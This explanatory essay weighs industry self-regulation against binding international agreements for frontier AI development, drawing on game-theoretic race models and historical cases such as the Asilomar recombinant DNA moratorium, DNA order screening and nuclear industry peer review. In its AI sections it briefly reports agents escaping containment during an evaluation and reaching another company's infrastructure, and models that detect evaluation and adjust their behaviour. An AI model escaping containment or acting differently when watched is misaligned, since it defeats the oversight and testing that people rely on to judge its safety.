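# Industry self-regulation or international political institutions: who should set the rules for developing advanced AI

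## Two ways of setting rules for AI development

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules and institutions that determine which AI systems people build, how quickly they build them and what precautions they take. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. These *frontier developers* have so far mostly set their own rules. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a late 2026 commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed such laws.

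One option is for AI companies to keep writing and enforcing their own norms, perhaps jointly and more strictly than before. The other is for states to make an international agreement that binds both themselves and the companies under their jurisdiction.

The people developing advanced AI do not consistently favour either approach. In July 2026 senior figures at the leading companies signed a short statement. According to The Decoder, its key point was that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools for coordinating do not exist yet. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted government support for an international effort to build those tools, so that the world could deliberately pace automated AI development. *Pacing* here means slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's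 chief scientist, signed the statement, but four months later he proposed that the companies agree on limits among themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

### From company promises to treaties

The two answers sit near the ends of a range, with at least two other arrangements between them.

- *Self-regulation*: firms or scientists write, apply and enforce the rules for their own work, and no law compels them. Pachocki's proposal is an example. So is the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* recounts.
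- *Supervised self-regulation*: an industry body writes and applies the rules, but a public authority must approve them and can enforce them. For frontier AI this is still mainly a proposal. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) makes the case that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.
- *National law*: a legislature obliges the developers within its reach to keep certain rules. California and the European Union already impose binding duties, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts with a voluntary process at the US federal level.
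- *Binding international agreement*: a treaty whose parties are legally obliged to keep certain rules and to impose them on the firms in their territory. No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, though drafts exist, among them *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

States that sign a treaty often also set up an *international institution*, a standing body that makes rules, inspects, or settles disputes under the agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches one for AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and pairs it with domestic regulation. Most treaties also rely on domestic law, because they bind governments and affect a company only when its own government passes a law.

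Approaches along this range differ in who can hold a developer to a rule, though the rule itself may stay the same. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes versions of a single scheme that differ only in this respect. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, the other developers hear of it and pause related work, and everybody resumes once the safety precautions reach a set threshold. In the loosest version, each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure alone. In a tighter version, the developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In an even tighter one, a single auditor evaluates the models of several companies.

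Voluntary rules can be adopted under strong pressure, and international agreements can be non-binding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) defines industry self-regulation as the absence of a legal mandate, and allows that companies may still be under strong pressure from customers, investors or fear for their reputation. In November 2026 Canada joined a French-led declaration on AI safety that Japan, Norway, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had endorsed. The declaration is not binding, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told reporters that it would never work without "teeth" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Although governments have signed it, a declaration like this is closer to self-regulation than to a treaty.

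### Rules on development and rules on use

Rules on *development* govern what a company may train, how fast it may go and under what safeguards, while rules on *use* govern who may run the finished model and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules on use that restrict their strongest cyber capabilities to users whose identity they have checked and whose access they can withdraw. Pachocki's limits would apply to development, before anyone outside the company had used the model.

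The difference matters because harm can begin before release, when a rule that covers only use does not apply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update notes that this and several similar incidents all happened in testing, before the systems reached any customer.

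Lawmakers who have tried to regulate AI development have mostly done so by counting computation. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and its developer then has extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Neither attaches any duty to the computation used to run the model afterwards. Ansari considers this a serious gap because a developer can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. A capability that needs 10^26 operations of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that uses more computation at run time. The line between development and use is therefore less firm than it looks, and a threshold that counts only training can be off by a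 factor of a hundred.

### What each side claims

Supporters of self-regulation hold that developers understand their own systems better than any official and can revise rules as fast as the technology changes. They think legislators and diplomats are likely to write the wrong rule and then struggle to change it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accordingly welcomed a voluntary commitment by leading AI companies as "in many ways a positive step", but found that it left other questions open.

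Supporters of international agreement argue that a promise binds only those who care to keep it. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them". Supporters likewise argue that if only one country adopts guardrails, the effort is largely symbolic. Fauchet nonetheless wants the leading companies to agree first on limits and on how to verify them.

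### A race between two developers

The two claims reflect a disagreement about incentives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argues that AI companies might all prefer that everyone take care and still fail to bring this about, which economists call a collective action problem.

In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to develop their next model carefully, with full testing and a willingness to delay, or fast. The numbers below are invented and stand for whatever a developer values, such as revenue, reputation and avoiding accidents. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

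| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast, so it goes fast. If A expects B to go fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast, so it still goes fast. B reasons in the same way. Both end up with 2, when both could have had 3 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and good faith does not remove it, because going fast is worth exactly 1 more to A however likely A thinks B is to be careful.

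But the trap depends on the payoffs, which can change. Askell and colleagues name five things that favour cooperation. One is trust that the other side will cooperate. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table: a larger reward for shared care (the 3), a smaller loss for the developer who is careful alone (the 1), a smaller gain for the one who is fast alone (the 4), and a worse result when everybody races (the 2). If customers and courts punished haste enough to bring the 4 down to 2.5, A would do better to be careful whenever it thought the chance of B being careful was above two in three, so its choice would depend on how much it trusted B. Askell and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why drug companies, who also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and the market have made them bear more of the cost of failure.

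#### Adding a penalty

A rule with a penalty works on the same numbers directly. Let *q* be the chance that somebody detects a fast developer, and *F* the penalty, in the units of the table. Speed now pays 4 − *qF* against a careful rival and 2 − *qF* against a fast one. Care pays 3 and 1. In both cases care is the better choice only if

*q* × *F* > 1.

If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than the lone fast developer stood to gain. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10. No court can collect more than a company owns, so raising the fine beyond that point adds no deterrence. Further deterrence then requires a better chance of detection or a non-financial sanction, such as closing the laboratory.

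#### Playing more than once

Real developers face each other again with every new model, which is the best formal argument that they might manage without a penalty. Suppose each developer stays careful as long as the other does, but if the other ever goes fast, goes fast from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that at *δ* = 0.5 a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1 today.

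Taking care in every round is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*). Going fast brings 4 once and then 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Care is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, care is worth 15 and going fast 12. At 0.25, going fast is worth about 4.7 and care 4. A patient developer will therefore hold back even without a regulator, because it expects its rival to respond in kind. Askell and colleagues warn that one-round examples tend to make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are.

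This argument depends on there being later rounds. Suppose a developer believes there is some chance, *w*, that getting ahead once will settle the race, after which it collects 4 in every round and no rival can retaliate. Restraint then requires *δ* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *w*)). This threshold is 0.5 when *w* is zero, as before, and rises to about 0.67 when *w* is 0.25. If *w* is 0.5 or higher, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint.

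Askell and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty in 2019, writing in a note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. They also considered the case for a definite finish line speculative, and said the race might continue indefinitely, with companies always trying to stay ahead. The question is less remote now, as Pachocki has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Nobody knows whether any lead would be decisive, but a developer who wrongly believes the next model will end the race has the same reason to hurry as one who is right.

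#### Free riders, coverage and verification

Suppose a country imposes an effective penalty on A, while B works in another country. A becomes careful and gets 1, while B stays fast and gets 4. B is a *free rider* because it benefits from A's restraint without exercising any. A is worse off than in the unregulated race, where it got 2. So a company can sincerely want a rule for everybody and still fight one that applies only to itself, and a government can feel the same about its own industry. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, which may tempt countries to compete for them with laxer rules.

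*Coverage* is the share of actors able to cause the harm who are bound by the rule. In the example, it is one half. A pledge among companies covers those that sign it, whatever country they are in. A national law covers everyone within its jurisdiction, whether or not they agree to it, but few outside it. A treaty makes rules compulsory across borders, but only in the territory of the states that join.

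Both routes need *verification*, a way for others to find out whether a rule is being kept. The effect of a penalty depends on *q*, the chance of detection. Under the grim trigger, B cannot respond to a breach it never notices, and a false alarm would end cooperation permanently. Askell and colleagues concede that their model oversimplifies this. Companies can be more or less careful, they may neglect safety without meaning to, and a vague agreement gives rivals no clear breach to react to.

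Developers have begun to consider how limits on AI development could be verified. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism for slowing down that others could check, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Pachocki suggested basing his limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A number is easier to check than a promise to be responsible, but he gave no value or date for the first limit, and somebody outside the company would still have to take the measurement. AI inspectors would also face a problem that nuclear inspectors don't have with uranium, because recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

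#### Whose payoffs?

Another limit of the table is that it lists only what the developers gain and lose. A collective action problem among companies can benefit everyone else. A price war is an example, and competition law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement that proposes shared safety standards, also credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. An agreement to be careful could therefore protect the public, or it could protect the companies from newcomers. Even 3 and 3 is the best outcome only by the developers' own gains and losses. The table leaves out harm to people who never bought the product, and they may bear much of the harm from an accident.

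### Six questions for comparing the approaches

Scientists, companies and governments have faced versions of this choice before, with genetic engineering, nuclear energy, chemicals and aircraft. Putting the same questions to each case makes the comparison fairer. Rost does this for six present-day arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI developers, with questions from political theory about legitimacy, accountability and the power to contest a decision. Rost is frank that one person made all the ratings and that six cases can suggest a pattern without proving a cause. The race between A and B points to a more practical set:

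1. Who knows enough to write the rule? Developers have the best view of their own systems, but Askell and colleagues doubted that even they could reliably measure how safe those systems are.
2. Who gains by breaking it, and how much? In the example the gain was 1 per round. A belief in a decisive lead makes it far larger.
3. Whom does the rule cover, and who able to do the same harm remains outside it?
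4. How would others see a breach, and would they see it in time to respond?
5. What follows a breach: a rival's retaliation, bad publicity, expulsion from an industry body, a fine, closure, or nothing?
6. Who had a say in the rule? For AI, Biometric Update observes, it is still unsettled which countries and communities will have a voice.

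## Genetic engineering: the Asilomar moratorium and the screening of DNA orders

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, at chosen points and join pieces from different species. The result, called *recombinant DNA*, could give a bacterium a new ability, such as making insulin. The same biologists voluntarily paused some of this work and drew up safety rules for the rest, and Congress never passed a law on it. Supporters of self-regulation have cited the case ever since. The companies that now sell DNA to order have also tried to regulate themselves, under harder conditions.

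### The moratorium and the conference

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumour genes, to bacterial genes. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that such hybrids might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his own staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents and weren't used to a microbiologist's precautions.

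By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group asked only for care in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, a wider class of work. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee and write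 guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine and *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), although nobody could enforce the letter and many scientists protested. The terms of the request probably helped, since the pause covered a short list of experiments and had a foreseeable end. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven signatories, so some of the people best placed to go ahead with the experiments had publicly promised not to. A laboratory that ignored the moratorium would have gained a lead of some months but lost standing among the colleagues who judged its papers and grant applications.

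About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Some of the better-known participants opposed any restriction. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), gives the majority view that most of the work should go ahead, provided that containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. It describes four levels of containment.

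| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards can be assessed accurately and should be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms, but no sign that they would be more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of an agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
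| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The choice of bacteria mattered as much for safety as the laboratory building. Biologists at the meeting realised they could breed strains that would die out if they escaped into nature. They thought this could make experiments many orders of magnitude safer, and they agreed to share the strains freely with other researchers.

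A few experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes. For everything else, Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. They described their risk estimates as provisional, since experience might raise or lower them.

### Rules attached to grants

The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the scientists had proposed, according to a summary of the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines gave each type of experiment two grades, one for the laboratory (P1 to P4) and one for the bacterium (EK1 to EK3). For EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

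At first the guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, but other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, explained that the guidelines were not law but that an agency could enforce them on anyone who took its money. The NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA projects, so for most university biologists the threat of losing a grant worked much as a legal penalty would.

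Companies did not depend on grants, and Johnson reported that most chose to comply with the guidelines although nobody could make them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives a different account, in which the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to follow the guidelines. Documents from the time support Johnson. According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, which explains a faster route for patent applications, the government had no statutory authority over institutions it did not fund. Instead, it offered the faster route only to applicants who certified that they complied with the guidelines, in whole or in part.

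So for grant-holders the system was already close to supervised self-regulation, and only for companies was it self-regulation in the strict sense.

Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, wanted guidelines rather than a statute because he thought scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them faster as the science changed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it, because the two roles conflicted. Fredrickson did make the process unusually open. His advisory committee met in public, and the NIH published the record of its deliberations. Canada and several western European countries also agreed to follow the guidelines, so the rules had some reach across borders without a treaty.

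### Cambridge and Congress

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first public body to make the rules compulsory for everyone in its territory. Harvard planned a special laboratory for the work in the city, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day Fredrickson released the guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 laboratories, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

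The council also asked a board of citizens to study the matter. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than those of the NIH. The citizens' broad agreement with the scientists suggests that public involvement would not necessarily have led to a ban.

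The Cambridge city council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance applied the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it, and banned experiments above a set level of hazard. If the NIH lowered its containment requirements, the affected experiments needed review and approval by a city committee. The committee could visit laboratories, and it had to set up a way for staff to report violations. Each institution's own safety committee needed a community member with no ties to the institution. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which would have been small for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

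Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. The most severe would have stopped all research until somebody had assessed the risks, while others would have licensed laboratories. Fredrickson's staff drafted the mildest, mainly to override local rules like those of Cambridge. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A 1980 bill would only have required those not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work. It also failed, so the gap in coverage remained.

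Meanwhile the case for a law was weakening, because the feared accidents had not happened. The NIH eased the guidelines in 1978 and twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with Allan Campbell that the guidelines become a voluntary code with no punishments. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17–3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

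### The case for and against Asilomar

Berg considers the conference a success because the scientists with the most to gain from carrying on raised the alarm themselves. He thinks this won the public's trust, and that the presence of journalists, who made up more than a tenth of the participants, strengthened it. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, treat the guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. They credit the researchers' willingness to pause exciting work and talk openly with other disciplines, the media and the public.

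The safety record supports this view less than it appears to. Berg reports hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health, but he also reports that the overwhelming view today is that the people who saw no risk in 1975 were right. If they were right, the laboratories would have been safe without guidelines, and nobody knows how well the rules would have contained a real danger. Companies' voluntary compliance is also limited evidence, because for most experiments the rules became cheaper to follow within a few years.

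The scientists did stop when they had reason to worry, and they relaxed their rules when the evidence changed. But they had unusual advantages. The field was small enough for its leaders to know one another, several of the most eminent signed the request for a pause, a leading journal published it, and one agency paid for most of the work. The prospect of legislation also helped. Berg writes that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules "to be set by others". Critics agree. *CRISPR Democracy*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay on the governance of gene editing, describes successful self-regulation as a tactic by which many American scientists avoided legislation. If both sides are right about the motive, Asilomar is poor evidence of what scientists would do if they did not expect the government to step in.

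Critics mainly object to who chose the questions. The organisers defined the problem as the accidental escape of an organism from a laboratory, the risk molecular biologists knew best. They kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. Participants said little about ecology and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Americans dominated the meeting, and nobody came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy said that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." According to the essay, the later fights over genetically modified crops brought back the questions that Asilomar had left out.

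Berg's reply is that those uses were still far off, while the experiments in question were about to begin, so a three-day meeting had to concentrate on whether the experiments were safe. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but it is less convincing on weapons, because governments already took that danger seriously. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Expertise was available too, since Matthew Meselson was both a pioneer of molecular biology and an authority on biological warfare, but he did not attend. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg seems to have chosen most of the delegates himself. When the NIH's advisory committee considered weapons in June 1982,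 it decided against adding a prohibition to the guidelines because it judged the treaty broad enough to cover the new techniques.

According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos described three rival accounts of the conference at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025. They present it as a model of responsibility, an elitist gathering, or a needless disruption of good research. The way the risks turned out supports the third account, but the scientists of 1974 could not have known that.

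Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to self-regulation, not its particular rules. Other fields, including AI, have borrowed that approach. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre, which produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that this meeting repeated Asilomar's fault of letting those who build a technology set the terms of debate about it.

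Several of the original organisers had doubts about copying the model. Blue and Hogan report that participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000 concluded that it no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had polarised, and commercial interests had given scientists conflicts of interest that undermined their authority to govern themselves. In 2004, Berg similarly thought that an Asilomar-style conference would fail on issues beset by "economic self-interest" and by deep ethical or religious conflict.

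### Screening DNA orders

A researcher who once had to extract a gene from an organism can now send its sequence to a commercial supplier and receive the synthetic DNA by post. The supplier is a natural checkpoint because it can refuse a dangerous order before the customer has the DNA.

In 2009 leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders. Software compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A specialist then reviews any match, because many harmless genes closely resemble harmful ones. The supplier also checks that the customer and their institution are genuine and are not on government lists of prohibited buyers. If doubts remain, it can ask what the DNA is for, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

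A handful of firms held most of the DNA synthesis market, so, as at Asilomar, a small group could reach agreement. Large pharmaceutical companies, important customers with reputations to protect, pressed their suppliers to screen orders. The US government followed in 2010 with its own guidance, which was voluntary and in some respects weaker than what the industry had already agreed to.

The consortium, an industry body, has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That figure probably overstates the protection, because a buyer refused by every member needs only one supplier among the remaining 20%. Such coverage would be impressive if the aim were to reduce total pollution, but it is much less reassuring when a single sale could be enough to cause harm.

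Non-members also have a commercial advantage. Screening requires software and specialists, delays some deliveries and occasionally means refusing a paying customer. A firm that skips it can charge less and ship sooner, while it free-rides on the public confidence that careful firms create. As DNA gets cheaper to make, the cost of checking an order becomes a larger part of its price, which makes skipping the check more tempting. The NIH could withhold grants from a biologist who ignored its guidelines, but the consortium can do little to a company that never joined.

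Even firms that screen may do it badly. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers, with the approval of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 sent the DNA. The test concerned only one virus, and the buyers were biosecurity researchers, which may have made their orders look more trustworthy than a criminal's would. Still, 36 failures are too many to blame on a few careless firms. Customers had not noticed the problem, because they have no way of seeing how well a supplier screens.

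Governments have since moved towards legal duties, though unevenly. In the United States, the White House published a framework in April 2024 that attached a condition to federal funding, as the NIH had in 1976. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. The requirement was due to take effect in spring 2025, but in May of that year President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Such a purchasing rule gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it does not bind private buyers or suppliers willing to forgo federally funded customers. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to close that gap by requiring suppliers to screen.

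The United Kingdom issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory for suppliers. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

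## Nuclear power stations and chemical plants: self-regulation with and without penalties

DNA suppliers agreed to screen orders before anyone had used their products to cause a disaster. US nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each organised themselves only after an accident in their industry, when the public had stopped distinguishing between careful and careless companies. Both industries wrote codes of good practice. The nuclear operators also inspected one another, and a government regulator could close their plants. For more than a decade, each chemical manufacturer assessed itself, and the trade association expelled no members.

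### Why one operator's accident threatened the rest

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. The staff there noticed in time, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 on the recommendation of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

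The fullest account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews. The operators were hostages in Rees's sense because another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public and Congress against all of them. Even the best-run company therefore had reason to worry about the worst-run one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains INPO's peer review the same way in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

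The Price-Anderson Act also requires every other operator to help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post very hostile to the NRC, Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with driving the operators to act.

Suppose an accident at any plant would cost every operator $1 billion, and better training at one company would cut the yearly chance of an accident there by 0.1 percentage points. The training would be worth $1 million a year to that company and $27 million a year to the industry, since INPO had 27 members when the NRC wrote its report. If it cost $5 million a year, the company would have no financial reason to pay for it, but the other 26 would want it to. The shared danger explains why operators wanted to press a careless company to improve, but not why that company would give way.

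### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including some members on loan from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches people work as well as reading the paperwork. A notice by IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union branch, describes one visit in which 20 evaluators spent two weeks following jobs across the site. At a closing meeting, they reported five strengths and two areas for improvement.

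INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 4. In the 1980s the scale had a fifth category. INPO doesn't publish the grades, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly to the evaluators, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade.

Once a year, INPO's president shows the grades to the operators' chief executives at a closed meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers. This works as a penalty only if the executive minds being embarrassed.

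Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. By 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer, required access to INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an insurer can more than offset this if it inspects the companies it covers, charges more for higher risks or refuses cover. Trout thinks the approach suits catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, where a company's customers put little pressure on it to be careful, and proposes a specialised mutual insurer for AI developers. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

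The last source of pressure is the NRC, which, unlike INPO, can fine an operator or order it to shut a reactor. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how much each kind of pressure could achieve. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted that management's response had been inadequate.

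In December 1984 INPO's evaluators told the chief executive that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. A year later they rated the plant "marginal", the lowest of the five categories, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate thought the company's managers were so defensive at the next meeting that he sent a special letter about it. He returned in April 1986 to complain privately about a mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The NRC criticised the same management that summer. By October the plant had improved slightly, to the second-lowest category.

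Neither body had yet discovered the worst of the problem. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers complained to management without result, then told the NRC. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office received the information on 24 March 1987, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down a week later. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, and NRC (1988) testimony to Congress added that their supervisors knew. In the company's own interviews, one witness described an occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep, and others recalled video games and paper-ball fights.

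INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. In September the company told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant. The NRC rejected this, and its chairman said that Peach Bottom would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That month INPO's evaluators again put the plant in the lowest category.

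In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. The company's two top executives left that year. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then the largest in its history, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. Two years without electricity to sell had cost the company far more than the fine.

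So INPO had identified the right weakness more than two years before the shutdown, but its inspections, grades and private warnings had not been enough to fix it. The company had reorganised its nuclear management a few months before the shutdown, but Austin admitted that this had not changed attitudes at the plant. The company's top executives left only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO still contributed something the NRC might not have achieved alone, because Pate asked for more than the NRC would necessarily have required before allowing a restart.

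The regulator was not always so firm. Security guards at the same plant later routinely slept on duty, again with management's knowledge, and in February 2008 the NRC responded with a mild finding. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC treated similar misconduct very differently. Guards do not run a reactor, which may explain some of the difference.

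### The improvement in nuclear safety, and its limits

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO's founding. A typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980, and one or none by 2000. The plants' electricity output rose from about 56% of its theoretical maximum in 1980 to about 88% in 2000.

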